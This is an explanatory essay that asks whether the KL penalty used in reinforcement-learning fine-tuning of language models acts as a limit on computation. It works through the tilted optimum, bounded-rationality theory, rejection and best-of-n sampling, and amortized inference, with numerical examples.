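# Does a KL penalty limit how much a trained network computes?

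## What is a KL penalty, and why would anyone call it a limit on computation?

A KL penalty is a term in the training objective of many AI systems. It lowers a model's score in proportion to how far the model's outputs have drifted from those of a fixed reference, usually an earlier version of the same model. The name refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers apply the penalty mostly in reinforcement learning, where each of a model's outputs receives a numerical reward and training adjusts the model to earn more reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind ChatGPT and similar systems, takes the reward from a model of human preferences. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that most implementations of the technique use a KL penalty.

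The same formula also appears in the theory of decision-making. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) proposes that an agent with limited resources balances the value of a choice against the resources needed to find it, and that the KL divergence from the agent's default behaviour measures those resources. If the proposal carries over to AI training, then a KL penalty limits computation, and a heavier penalty produces a model that computes less. That inference may be wrong, and we need some definitions to see where it could fail.

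### The objective

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible output for a given input. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) treats a language model as a policy whose input is a prompt and whose output is a whole response, and a reward function scores the pair. The model generates the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes one forward pass, or run of the network. The first layer takes in numbers that encode the text so far, each layer transforms them using weights fixed during training, and the last layer outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of the response is the product of the drawn tokens' probabilities.

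The reference distribution is another policy, which stays frozen throughout training. It is usually the model as it stood just before reinforcement learning began. For a given prompt, the KL divergence between the policy π and the reference is

KL(π, ref) = Σ π(y) · log [ π(y) / ref(y) ],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. In words, it is the average log ratio between the two probabilities, with the average taken over responses that the policy itself produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with base 2 it is the bit (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

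Because of the averaging, a response that the policy produces often and the reference almost never produces adds a lot to the divergence, while a response that the policy has dropped adds nothing. If the policy ever produces an output that has zero probability under the reference, the divergence is infinite. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) lists this as a defect and illustrates it with three policies that look unequally close to the reference but all have infinite divergence from it. This is mostly not a problem for language models because they give nearly every token some probability, although *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small.

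In practice, people estimate the KL from sampled responses instead of summing over all possible ones. Lambert's code shows the usual method, which is to sample a response from the policy, run the policy and the reference once each over the finished text, and subtract the reference's log-probability from the policy's. The average of these differences is the estimate.

Training then seeks the policy that maximizes

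J(π) = E[reward] − β · KL(π, ref),

averaged over prompts. The penalty weight β is the price of one nat in units of reward. Engineers have a practical reason for paying it. The reward is typically a learned stand-in for what people want, and a policy that pursues the stand-in too hard starts to score well while getting worse. Lambert lists the symptoms, among them repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well and ends in a badly wrong answer. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model saw training data and where the language is known to be sound, as *From Approximation to Emergence* explains it. Saving computation does not come into it.

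Some developers leave the penalty out. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, sets the penalty's coefficient β to zero because earlier work suggested that models perform better without it. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026), advocates of this choice consider the penalty too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

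### The tilted optimum

For any β above zero, and any reward with an upper bound, J has exactly one maximizer among all possible distributions. It is the tilted optimum:

π*(y) = ref(y) · exp(reward(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of ref(y) · exp(reward(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

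The proof takes a few lines. Write out KL(π, π*), the divergence of an arbitrary policy from the tilted optimum, and substitute the formula for π*. The logarithm splits into three parts, which leaves KL(π, ref) − E[reward]/β + log Z. The first two terms together are −J(π)/β, so

J(π) = β · [ log Z − KL(π, π*) ].

A KL divergence is never negative, so J can never exceed β log Z, and it reaches that value only when π equals π*. The identity also applies to a network that cannot represent π* exactly because, as Dymetman stresses, maximizing J over any restricted family of policies is the same as finding the member with the smallest KL(π, π*). Training a language model with a KL penalty is therefore an attempt to match a target distribution. Training uses approximate methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), which adjust the weights based on sampled responses, rather than computing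 the target by listing every response.

As β goes to infinity, the exponential factor tends to 1 for every response, so the tilted optimum approaches the reference. As β goes to zero, the probability of every response without the highest reward tends to 0. For right-or-wrong rewards, Dymetman shows that the limit is the reference conditioned on being right, so correct responses keep the same probabilities relative to one another. When β is exactly zero, however, every distribution over correct responses is equally optimal, including one that always gives the same correct response.

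### An example in numbers

Suppose the reference answers a hard question correctly with probability 0.001, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The tilt multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β), where β is the penalty weight. The reference's odds are 1 to 999, so setting β to 1/ln 999, or about 0.145, makes the odds even, and the tilted optimum is right half the time. Its KL from the reference is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.999), or about 2.76 nats, which is just under 4 bits.

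| Penalty weight β | Right answers at the tilted optimum | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 0.51 |
| 0.145 | 50% | 2.76 |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 6.43 |
| 0.05 | 99.9998% | 6.91 |

The best policy under this objective is wrong half the time, even though a policy that is always right exists. Perfect accuracy takes ln 1000, or 6.91 nats, and at 0.145 per nat the penalty is almost exactly 1, which cancels the whole reward. The policy that is right half the time has an expected reward of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.40, for a net of 0.10. The reference has no penalty and a net of 0.001. Accuracy and β determine each other, so Dymetman suggests that developers choose the accuracy they want and solve for β, which is hard to interpret on its own.

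### Bounded rationality

Classical decision theory describes a perfectly rational agent as one that always picks the option with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is. This description leaves out the work of finding that option. Herbert Simon, the economist who gave bounded rationality its name, objected in the 1950s that real decision-makers have limited time, knowledge and computing power, and commonly settle for an option that is good enough. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope that would be eaten by a predator if it compared every escape route before choosing one.

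Simon's idea has several formal descendants, which differ in what they treat as the bound. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) lists several, including models that subtract an explicit penalty for computation from utility, theories that replace optimization with simple rules of thumb, and bounded optimality, which looks for the best program that a given machine can run. The paper's own version puts the bound on information. An agent starts with a prior, which is its choice probabilities before any deliberation. Deliberation changes the prior into a final set of choice probabilities, and the agent incurs a larger penalty the further these are from the prior.

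Ortega and Braun use an example from physics to explain why the cost should be a logarithm. Using a piston to confine a single gas molecule to a fraction p of its box, at constant temperature, takes work proportional to −log p and fixes −log p units of information about where the molecule is. They then generalize by assuming that the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities depends only on probability, that rarer targets have a higher cost, and that costs add up when the narrowing happens in stages. Only a logarithm satisfies all three conditions. In the example, the right answers have probability 0.001 under the reference, so the cost of picking them out would be 6.91 nats, the same as the KL of the policy that is always right. In a later argument, the same logarithm comes from modelling deliberation as random search.

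### One formula, two readings

From these premises Ortega and colleagues arrive at a quantity they call the free energy, after its counterpart in physics:

F[P] = Σ P(x) · U(x) − (1/α) · Σ P(x) · log [ P(x) / Q(x) ].

They label the first sum "Expected Utility" and the second "Information Cost". With the symbols translated, their expression matches the training objective J term for term.

| In training | In the theory |
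|---|---|
| Policy π | Choice probabilities after deliberation, P |
| Reference distribution | Prior choice probabilities, Q |
| Reward | Utility, U |
| Penalty weight β | 1/α, where α is the "inverse temperature" |
| KL penalty | Information cost |
| Tilted optimum | Bounded-rational choice |

The notation shifts from paper to paper. The 2011 paper writes α where the training objective has β, and the 2012 paper uses β for the inverse, so a large β there corresponds to a weak penalty. The maximizer is the same in all of them. (One detail differs: Ortega and colleagues give the weak-penalty limit as a uniform distribution over the best options, which holds only if the prior was uniform over them.)

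Ortega and Braun interpret the two ends differently. They describe the weak-penalty limit as a perfectly rational actor and the strong-penalty limit as an actor without resources, who can do no better than follow the prior. On this reading, the model in the example has enough resources to be right half the time and too few to do better. The exact match also has a history. Dymetman traces the training objective to a branch of control theory from the mid-2000s, and Ortega and Braun cite related methods from that branch as a special case of their framework.

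A shared formula is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Ortega and colleagues note in a footnote that for any policy, one can construct an objective that the policy maximizes. So the fact that a trained model is near the maximum of a free energy doesn't show that the KL term measures any computation. They also state as their central assumption that all the constraints on an agent's deliberation can be condensed into the single parameter α, but engineers who set β to keep a chatbot from drifting into nonsense don't make that assumption.

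The two settings also differ in timing. In the theory, the agent starts each decision at its prior and does the work of moving away from it during that decision. In training, the weights move away from the reference over many updates, and the trained network then answers each question with ordinary forward passes. This is called amortized inference. The 2.76 nats in the example might measure something about the training run, something about each answer, or only the gap between two sets of probabilities.

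There are three possibilities for the label "boundedly rational." The first is that it fits the training process, in which case the KL would have to track the effort a training run takes. Training the example model to 6.91 nats would have to take more samples or updates than training it to 2.76, and this relation would have to hold across tasks for the KL to be a good measure of effort.

The theory could instead describe the learned policy. Then a finished network with a small KL would have to do less computation per answer than one with a large KL, and its mistakes would have to come from that shortage. The example shows how demanding this is. There, β set the target's success rate at one half, so a network that reproduced the target exactly would fail on half its attempts however much it computed. The theory instead attributes the model's failures to a limit on how much it can compute.

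The label "limit on computation" could also fit neither training nor the finished policy. Anyone who holds this view needs examples, both among training runs and among finished policies, of equal KL with very different amounts of computation, or of equal computation with very different KL. They would also need to explain what the penalty does limit, since it plainly limits something. For example, at β = 0.145, any policy that is right more than half the time scores lower on J than the tilted optimum.

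## When does the KL term measure computation?

The KL between a policy and its reference tracks how much work an agent does when the agent can find good answers only by drawing candidates from the reference and testing them. The logarithm of the number of candidates it has to test tends to rise with the KL, but the two are rarely equal. For a hard question that the reference answers correctly once in 1,000 tries, a policy that is right half the time takes about 30 times as many draws as the exponential of its KL.

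### A search that draws and tests

Ortega and colleagues model deliberation as a search with two sets. The reference set contains everything the agent might consider, and the target set, which lies inside it, contains everything the agent would accept. In each round the agent draws a candidate at random from the reference set, stops if the candidate is in the target, and otherwise draws again. If each draw hits the target with probability p, the number of draws N has the average

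E[N] = 1/p.

An agent that accepts one candidate in 1,000 therefore makes 1,000 draws on average.

To turn this count into a cost, Ortega and colleagues use the same three conditions as in their generalization of the piston example. The logarithm comes from the condition that costs add up over stages. Suppose an agent narrows its candidates to a tenth, and then narrows those to a hundredth. The probabilities multiply (1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000) while the costs have to add, so a cost function f must satisfy f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). Only multiples of −log p do this and also rise as p falls, which gives

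cost = −(1/α) · log p = (1/α) · log E[N].

As before, α is 1/β.

So the theory's penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of draws, and going from 100 draws to 1,000 adds the same penalty as going from 1 to 10. But on hardware, the thousandth draw uses as much electricity as the first. Suppose that on the hard question, each draw instead reduces the reward by a fixed amount. If that amount is below 0.001, another draw is always worth making, because it has a 0.001 chance of earning a reward of 1 regardless of earlier failures, so the agent searches until it is right. If the amount is above 0.001, the agent never searches. Unless the amount is exactly 0.001, the agent has no reason to aim at being right half the time, which is what the KL penalty selects at β = 0.145.

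### Where the KL enters

The search above has a single target, but the theory needs the cost of moving from the prior Q to the final choice probabilities P. Ortega and colleagues draw both as regions. Q is a large region divided into one part per option, and P is a smaller region inside it, divided in different proportions. The cost of getting from Q to P is −(1/α) times the logarithm of the fraction of Q that P covers. They rewrite that single number as a sum:

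total cost = Σ P(x) · cost(x) + (1/α) · KL(P, Q).

In this sum, cost(x) is the amount needed to hit the target if the agent already knew it would end up with option x. The KL is the additional amount needed because the agent doesn't know which option that will be.

They then define the utility of an option as the negative of cost(x), plus a constant, so the policy that minimizes the total search cost also maximizes the free energy. The KL is therefore only one part of the search cost, and the utility accounts for the rest. But in AI training, nobody derives the reward from the difficulty of a search. To connect reward to search difficulty, we need a procedure in which the reward determines how hard it is for a candidate to be accepted.

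### The rejection sampler

Ortega and colleagues supply one, a standard method called rejection sampling. The agent draws an option x from the reference and accepts it with probability

exp( α · [U(x) − U*] ),

where U(x) is the option's utility and U* is the highest utility that any option has. If the agent doesn't accept the option, it draws again. An option with the highest utility always gets through, and every drop of 1/α in utility divides the chance of acceptance by e, or about 2.7. The options that get through follow the tilted optimum exactly. The agent never has to compute the normalizing sum Z.

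Each draw succeeds with probability Z / exp(αU*), so the average number of draws is exp(αU*)/Z. The KL of the tilted optimum from the reference is α · E[U] − log Z, where E[U] is the expected utility under the tilted optimum. Putting the two together gives

log E[N] = KL + α · (U* − E[U]).

The second term is how far the policy falls short of the best possible utility, converted into nats. It can't be negative, so the KL is a lower bound on the logarithm of the number of draws. *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors* (Grau-Moya and Braun, 2015) states that the sampler needs at least exp(KL) draws on average.

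For the hard question at β = 0.145, α is 6.91. The sampler accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in 999. A thousand draws contain on average one right answer and 999 wrong ones, so the sampler produces one output per 500 draws, and half of its outputs are right. The logarithm of 500 is 6.21 nats. The KL accounts for 2.76 of these, and the other 3.45 are α times the shortfall in utility, which is one half.

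| Penalty weight β | Right answers | exp(KL) | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 1.7 | 129 |
| 0.145 | 50% | 16 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 620 | 957 |
| 0.05 | 99.9998% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An agent that must answer with one of its own draws can't use fewer draws on average than rejection sampling does. To give a right answer half the time, it must draw a right answer at least half the time. The average number of right answers among its draws is 0.001 times the average number of draws, so it needs at least 500 draws on average. With 16 draws, it would find a right answer only 1.6% of the time. The same argument applies to every possible output y, so the average number of draws can't be lower than the largest value of π*(y)/ref(y), which is called the coverage coefficient. Rejection sampling needs exactly this many draws on average, so the amount of search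 needed to produce one answer from the tilted optimum, measured in nats, is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient.

The KL is the average of the log ratio and the log coverage coefficient is its maximum, so the two agree when every output the policy produces has the same ratio, as with a pass/fail filter. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) studies how to make a language model satisfy a hard constraint, such as including a particular string. The paper's sampler draws responses until one passes. The KL of the accepted responses' distribution from the model that supplies the draws is exactly −log of the acceptance rate, which is the log of the average number of draws. The last row of the table, where the penalty is very weak, is close to this case.

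The size of the gap depends on how utility is distributed over the options. Ortega and colleagues ran their sampler on a million options with a uniform prior, where the utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. Many options were nearly as good as the best, and the number of options the sampler inspected grew roughly in proportion to α. For large α, the formula gives about 2α draws and a gap of about 1 nat, so the KL is a good guide to the number of draws in this case. The number of options made no difference as long as the distribution of utilities stayed the same.

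The sampler also needs to know U*. Any value above the true maximum still produces the correct distribution, but it wastes draws. If the agent in the example believed that a reward of 2 was possible, it would accept right answers only one time in 999 and wrong ones even more rarely, so it would need 499,500 draws per answer instead of 500. The probabilities of its answers and the KL would stay the same.

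### Starting from a better reference

The number of draws a search needs depends on the distribution that supplies the candidates. Grau-Moya and Braun simulated an agent that used rejection sampling to choose among ten actions in each of five environments. After every decision, the agent shifted its prior slightly towards the action it had accepted. The average number of draws fell over time as the prior approached the best single prior for all five environments. Agents with a weaker penalty needed more draws throughout and took longer to converge.

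Kim and colleagues do something similar with language models. They first train a copy of the model to satisfy the constraint more often, then draw from the copy and keep only the responses that pass. The KL from the ideal distribution (the original model conditioned on passing) to the copy equals the logarithm of the average number of draws plus a non-negative term, so it is an upper bound on that logarithm. The extra term measures how far the filtered output is from the ideal. Their sampler doesn't correct for the copy's preference for some passing responses over others, whereas the exact rejection sampler would, using more draws. KL is thus a lower bound on the logarithm of the average number of draws when a search reproduces its target exactly, but may be an upper bound when the search only approximates its target.

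### Best-of-n

Developers who search at inference time often use a simpler procedure, best-of-n sampling. They draw n responses from the reference, score each with the reward function and return the one with the highest score. The procedure therefore computes n responses and n scores.

We can work out the KL by ranking responses by reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If no two responses tie, a single draw from the reference has a uniformly distributed rank u. The best of n draws has rank u with density n · u^(n−1), which is also the ratio between the two policies at that rank. The average of log u over the winners is −1/n, so the KL is

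log n − (n−1)/n.

Sixteen draws therefore give a KL of 1.84 nats, and 256 draws give 4.55. For large n the KL is about 1 nat below log n, so exp(KL) underestimates the number of draws by a factor of about e. The ratio is largest at the top rank, where it equals n, so the log coverage coefficient is exactly log n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for the Rényi divergences, a family that includes the KL at order 1 and gives more weight to the largest ratios as the order rises. The bound for best-of-n is log n − (n−1)/n at order 1 and approaches log n at high orders.

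In everyday practice, the KL comes closest to measuring computation in best-of-n sampling, and researchers use it that way. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) use the formula to measure how strongly best-of-n optimizes against a reward model. They stopped at n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats, because the computation required grows exponentially with the KL. Generating and scoring that many responses for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100 data-centre GPU, even though the model generating them had only 1.4 billion parameters. At the same rate, reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 responses per prompt and 3,400 GPU hours.

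The formula is only exact without ties, however. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, point out that much of the literature treats it as an equality and prove that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, of which one is better. The best of n draws is the worse output with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the KL can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many draws the agent makes. The formula gives 5.91 nats for a thousand draws. For the hard question, the best of 693 draws is right half the time and has a KL of 2.76 nats, where the formula gives 5.54. (An agent that stops at the first right answer cuts the average from 693 to 500 draws.)

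Beirami and colleagues also bound the formula's error. If every response has a different reward and no response has a probability above δ under the reference, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, so the formula is accurate when n² is much smaller than 1/δ. In that case, drawing the same response twice is unlikely. Long texts may well meet the limit on probability, because each exact text is so improbable. Right-or-wrong rewards break the requirement that rewards differ, since thousands of different texts can share the same score.

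### Estimating an average

Rejection sampling and best-of-n both have to return an answer. An agent that only needs to estimate a property of the tilted optimum, such as how often its answers are right, can use importance sampling instead. It draws n outputs from the reference, multiplies the quantity of interest for each by π*(y)/ref(y), and averages the results.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that importance sampling needs about exp(KL) draws for an accurate estimate, provided the log ratio stays close to its average when outputs come from the target. With somewhat more draws the error is small, and with somewhat fewer there is a good chance that the estimate is far off. They extend the result to tilted distributions, the family that the KL penalty produces. So under this condition, the KL alone predicts how many draws importance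 sampling needs, without the extra term for lost utility.

One of their examples compares two binomial distributions, which we can read as a KL-penalty problem. The reference is 100 fair coin tosses, the reward is the number of heads, and the penalty weight is about 1.18. The tilted optimum is then 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Its KL is 8.23 nats, so importance sampling needs about 3,700 draws. The log ratio has a standard deviation of about 3.9 nats, so this estimate is accurate only to within a factor of about 50 in either direction. Rejection sampling would take 1.4¹⁰⁰ draws, or about 4 × 10¹⁴, to produce a single outcome. It has to allow for 100 heads in a row, where the ratio is at its maximum, while importance sampling can ignore that outcome because the target almost never produces it.

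The traditional way to choose the sample size uses the variance of the estimate and depends on the average ratio instead of the average log ratio. It gives about 2.8 million draws here, which Chatterjee and Diaconis consider unnecessarily many. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives minimum sample sizes from both the KL and the chi-squared divergence, which is the average ratio minus one. The appropriate measure depends on what the agent wants to estimate.

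The condition on the log ratio fails for the hard question. At β = 0.145, half of the tilted optimum's outputs have a log ratio of 6.21 and the other half have −0.69, so no output has the average value of 2.76. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a similar case, in which the reference is uniform over N points and the target puts about half its probability on one of them. Importance sampling then needs many more than N draws to work. The estimate from the KL, exp(KL), is only about √N/2 draws, or 500 for a million points, so its error grows without limit as the good answer gets rarer.

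Chatterjee and Diaconis construct the case to show that a sensible check can miss the problem. The check is whether a single draw carries a large share of the total weight. If an agent draws 100 answers to the hard question, there is a 90% chance that all of them are wrong. In that case they have equal weights, so the check passes and the agent concludes that the tilted optimum is never right. An agent that hasn't found the good answers therefore can't tell from its draws how much longer it should search.

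*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with an exact condition for estimates of a rare event's probability. The estimate converges if and only if the ratio at an output drawn from the target becomes negligible compared with n, the number of draws. This condition concerns nearly all of the target's outputs, whereas an average can hide a large minority with huge ratios. In the hard question the ratio is 500 for half the outputs, so n has to be much larger than 500. The paper also shows that, without any extra condition, the estimate converges if log n is much larger than the KL. This guarantee is crude, since it requires n to exceed the exponential of the KL by a very large factor.

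### What the search model assumes

All of these results count draws, and the number of draws measures computation only if the agent can do nothing but draw options and test them. Ortega and colleagues explicitly assume that checking an option's utility takes a constant number of steps and that the options have no structure the agent could use. Their example is finding the longest straw in a large, disordered heap, where they see no obvious improvement over pulling straws at random until one is long enough.

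The first condition is reasonable when a reward model can score a response in one pass. It is less reasonable for tasks such as reviewing a research plan, where checking a candidate could take far more computation than drawing it. Even if every check took the same amount of computation, the KL couldn't compare agents whose draws take different amounts, since a draw from a model with a trillion parameters takes much more computation than a draw from one with a billion. The sampler can also test many candidates in parallel, so the number of draws measures total work but is a poor measure of how long the agent takes.

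The condition on structure fails more easily. For example, a random guess at a three-digit code opens a lock with probability 0.001, so a policy that always enters the right code has a KL of 6.91 nats from random guessing. If the lock gives no feedback until it opens, an agent guessing at random needs 1,000 guesses on average to find the code. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, the agent can find each digit separately in ten guesses on average, or 30 in all. The reference, the final policy and the KL are the same in both cases.

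Similar shortcuts exist for language, because an agent can often judge a response before finishing it. Blockwise best-of-n chooses between candidate continuations a few tokens at a time, using a learned estimate of how well each partial response will turn out. Beirami and colleagues report that it generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL with an n ten times smaller than ordinary best-of-n. Tree search uses partial scores in a similar way.

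Training differs most from drawing samples and testing them, because it changes the weights that produce the samples. Coste and colleagues used both best-of-n and PPO. They trained the PPO policies for 3,000 steps, and some runs passed a KL of 150. They calculate KL differently for the two methods, so the scales aren't strictly comparable. But if we take the PPO figure at face value, a search would need at least e¹⁵⁰ draws per answer, or about 10⁶⁵, to reproduce a policy 150 nats from its reference.

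## What changes when a network learns to give the answer directly?

The PPO policies that Coste and colleagues trained answer a prompt with a single response, without such a search. The search for good responses happened during training, and the weights store the result. The term "amortized inference" comes from accounting, where amortizing means spreading a large initial cost over later years.

Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, described algorithms that do computation upfront so that they can answer many later questions quickly. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, argued that human reasoning does something similar. It doesn't seem to be memoryless, their term for an algorithm that handles each question independently, so that answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different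 ones. Their example is a picture that most viewers find extremely hard to make out at first, but once viewers have recognized the dalmatian in it, they recognize it instantly from then on.

To test for this kind of reuse, they asked 146 people about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. An officer defected with probability 0.7 if his superior had defected and 0.3 if not. One question was whether a mid-ranking officer had defected, given what his two subordinates did. A harder question was whether the general had defected, given what the same two subordinates and the other mid-ranking officer did. When the easier question came first, a person's answer to it helped predict their answer to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). When it came later, there was no significant correlation. In a second experiment, people answered the harder question faster after seeing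 the easier one. These effects are small. Storing an intermediate answer is also simpler than what a trained network does, because the network has to handle questions that weren't in its training data.

The agent in Ortega and colleagues' theory is memoryless in that it incurs the full information cost again even if it made the same decision a minute ago. Grau-Moya and Braun's agent shifts its prior towards the actions it has accepted, which is a step towards amortization.

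### Two problems with the same target

An agent that searches solves a separate problem for each question x. It looks for the distribution q over answers that maximizes

E_q[reward(x, y)] − β · KL(q, ref(·|x)),

and it starts from scratch when the next question arrives. A developer who trains a network solves one problem for all questions together, which is to find the weights θ that maximize

average over x of { E_πθ[reward(x, y)] − β · KL(πθ(·|x), ref(·|x)) },

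where πθ is the policy that the weights produce. Once training ends, the developer keeps θ and no longer needs the reward function or the reference. The searching agent needs both every time it answers.

*Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge et al., 2020) uses a pair of objectives like these to classify reinforcement learning algorithms. Most planning methods, which work out a sequence of actions for the current situation, solve the per-question problem, while policy gradient methods, such as PPO, solve the shared one. The paper's objectives reward entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) instead of penalizing KL. The two are equivalent if the reference is uniform over n options, because the KL is then log n minus the entropy.

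If a network could represent the tilted optimum for every question, both problems would have the same solution, because an average is highest when every term is highest. Real networks fall short of this optimum, and the shortfall is called the amortization gap.

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge's post for the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes direct optimizers from amortized ones. A direct optimizer, such as a chess program that searches a tree of moves, works on the position in front of it and can search deeper if it has more time. An amortized optimizer has learned a mapping from situations to solutions and applies it. Extra time doesn't improve a single forward pass, so extra computation has to go into training. Millidge argues that with unlimited computation, the direct optimizer would find the best solution, while the amortized one would still only model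 the solutions in its training data as well as possible.

A reader objected in the comments that this depends on where the data comes from. A reinforcement learning agent can use extra computation to generate more experience, and with enough of it the data would include whatever a direct optimizer could find. For KL-penalized training, the objection seems partly right to me, because the rejection sampler and the network have the same target, so a perfectly trained network would give the same probabilities as the sampler.

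### What a training run pays for

On the hard question with β at 0.145, the rejection sampler makes an average of 500 draws per answer, and half of its answers are right. A network trained to match the same tilted optimum is also right half the time, but it needs only one draw. If a response is 1,000 tokens long, the sampler makes about 500,000 forward passes per answer and the network makes 1,000.

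Suppose training used a million responses. The network saves 499 responses per answer, so the savings match the computation used in training after 1,000,000/499, or about 2,000 queries. This assumes that all responses take the same amount of computation, but a training response takes more than a plain draw because training also updates the weights. If it takes four times as much, the savings match the training computation after about 8,000 queries. Either number is small for a service that answers millions of questions.

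The next table repeats the calculation for other penalty weights, with the simplifying assumption that training always takes a million responses.

| Penalty weight β | Sampler's draws per answer | Network's responses per answer | Queries until training pays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 | 584,000 |
| 0.2 | 129 | 1 | 7,800 |
| 0.145 | 500 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 957 | 1 | 1,050 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

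β controls how much computation the sampler does. Raising it from 0.05 to 1 cuts the search from 1,000 draws to fewer than three. For the network, the same change alters only the probabilities of the answers. Training changes the values that the network multiplies but not the number of multiplications in a forward pass, which depends on the number of layers, their width and the length of the text.

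The savings also depend on the new questions resembling the training questions. The sampler works even on unfamiliar questions, as long as someone can check the answers and the reference sometimes gets them right.

### Same outputs, same score

For a single question, the training objective is

J = Σ π(y) · [ reward(y) − β · log( π(y) / ref(y) ) ].

This formula depends on the network only through π(y), the probabilities of its responses. It doesn't include the number of layers, the number of operations or the electricity they use. Two networks that give the same probabilities therefore have the same expected reward, KL and J, whatever β is.

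Such a pair is easy to construct. In most language models, each layer adds its output to the numbers it received and passes on the sum. Inserting 30 more layers whose output weights are all zero into a 30-layer network leaves the probability of every response unchanged, because the new layers add nothing, but each forward pass then takes about twice as much computation. Raising β lowers the score of both networks by the same amount. A KL penalty therefore gives a developer no reason to choose the network that computes less, and does not steer training toward it.

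This doesn't contradict the lower bound on the number of draws, which holds only for an agent that must answer with one of its draws from the reference. A trained network draws from its own distribution instead.

β can affect computation indirectly in two ways. First, changing β changes the target, and some targets may take more computation to produce than others. Computation would then depend on which answers are likely under the target, and the KL would be a good measure of it only if distant targets were reliably harder to produce. Second, the objective affects response length, because a longer response has its own probability, and each extra token takes another forward pass. Neither effect penalizes the operations inside a pass.

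A defender of the bounded-rationality reading might answer that training depends on more than its objective. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, may reach some solutions more easily than others, and it could happen to favour networks that compute less. If so, that tendency would come from the architecture and the training procedure. Attributing it to the penalty would require showing that it grows with β among networks with the same outputs.

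### Turning best-of-n into a single response

Researchers have tested whether a network can learn to answer directly, without the search it would otherwise run for every question. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from the observation that language models are often better at judging a response than at producing a good one. Calculating the probability a model gives to a finished response is easy, but finding the most probable response is, in the worst case, computationally intractable. The researchers use "sharpening" to mean training that shifts a model towards the responses it already rates most highly.

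In the simplest version, the reward is the log-probability of the response under the original model, so training uses no outside feedback. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal distribution is the original distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β and normalized. At β = 1, every probability is squared before normalizing, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most likely response.

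One method optimizes this KL-penalized objective. The other runs best-of-n sampling on each training prompt and trains the network to produce the highest-scoring samples, so that the trained network can answer new prompts without a search.

Huang and colleagues used 50 responses per prompt and measured accuracy against the original model with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. The trained models gave one response per question. Phi3.5-Mini, a small model, improved by about 19% on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by 12% on a logical reasoning task and by 2% on elementary school mathematics. Mistral-7B improved by about 9% on MATH, with a margin of error of more than 5. These results probably overstate the method's benefit, because Huang and colleagues tested only combinations of model and task where best-of-n had already worked well, and reported the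 best version of the model saved during training. The results show that a network can absorb part of the benefit of a search, but not necessarily all of it.

The tasks were also favourable because the original models almost always produced at least one correct answer in 50 draws. On the running example's hard question, 50 draws contain a right answer only 4.9% of the time, so a training set built this way would contain almost entirely wrong answers to that question.

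Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only by drawing responses and evaluating their probabilities needs a number of training samples at least proportional to a coverage coefficient. Their coefficient is the average over prompts of one divided by the original probability of the best response, which is the coverage coefficient of the tilted optimum as β approaches zero. The best-of-n method comes close to this minimum. So a searching agent draws responses for every query, while a network that learns to answer directly needs those draws only once, during training.

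Even there they aren't always necessary. For a simple family of models whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, and under some further assumptions, a method that actively explores needs a number of samples that grows with the number of features, while the coverage coefficient can grow exponentially with that number. Like the clicks of the lock, this structure lets the learner find the best response without stumbling on it by chance.

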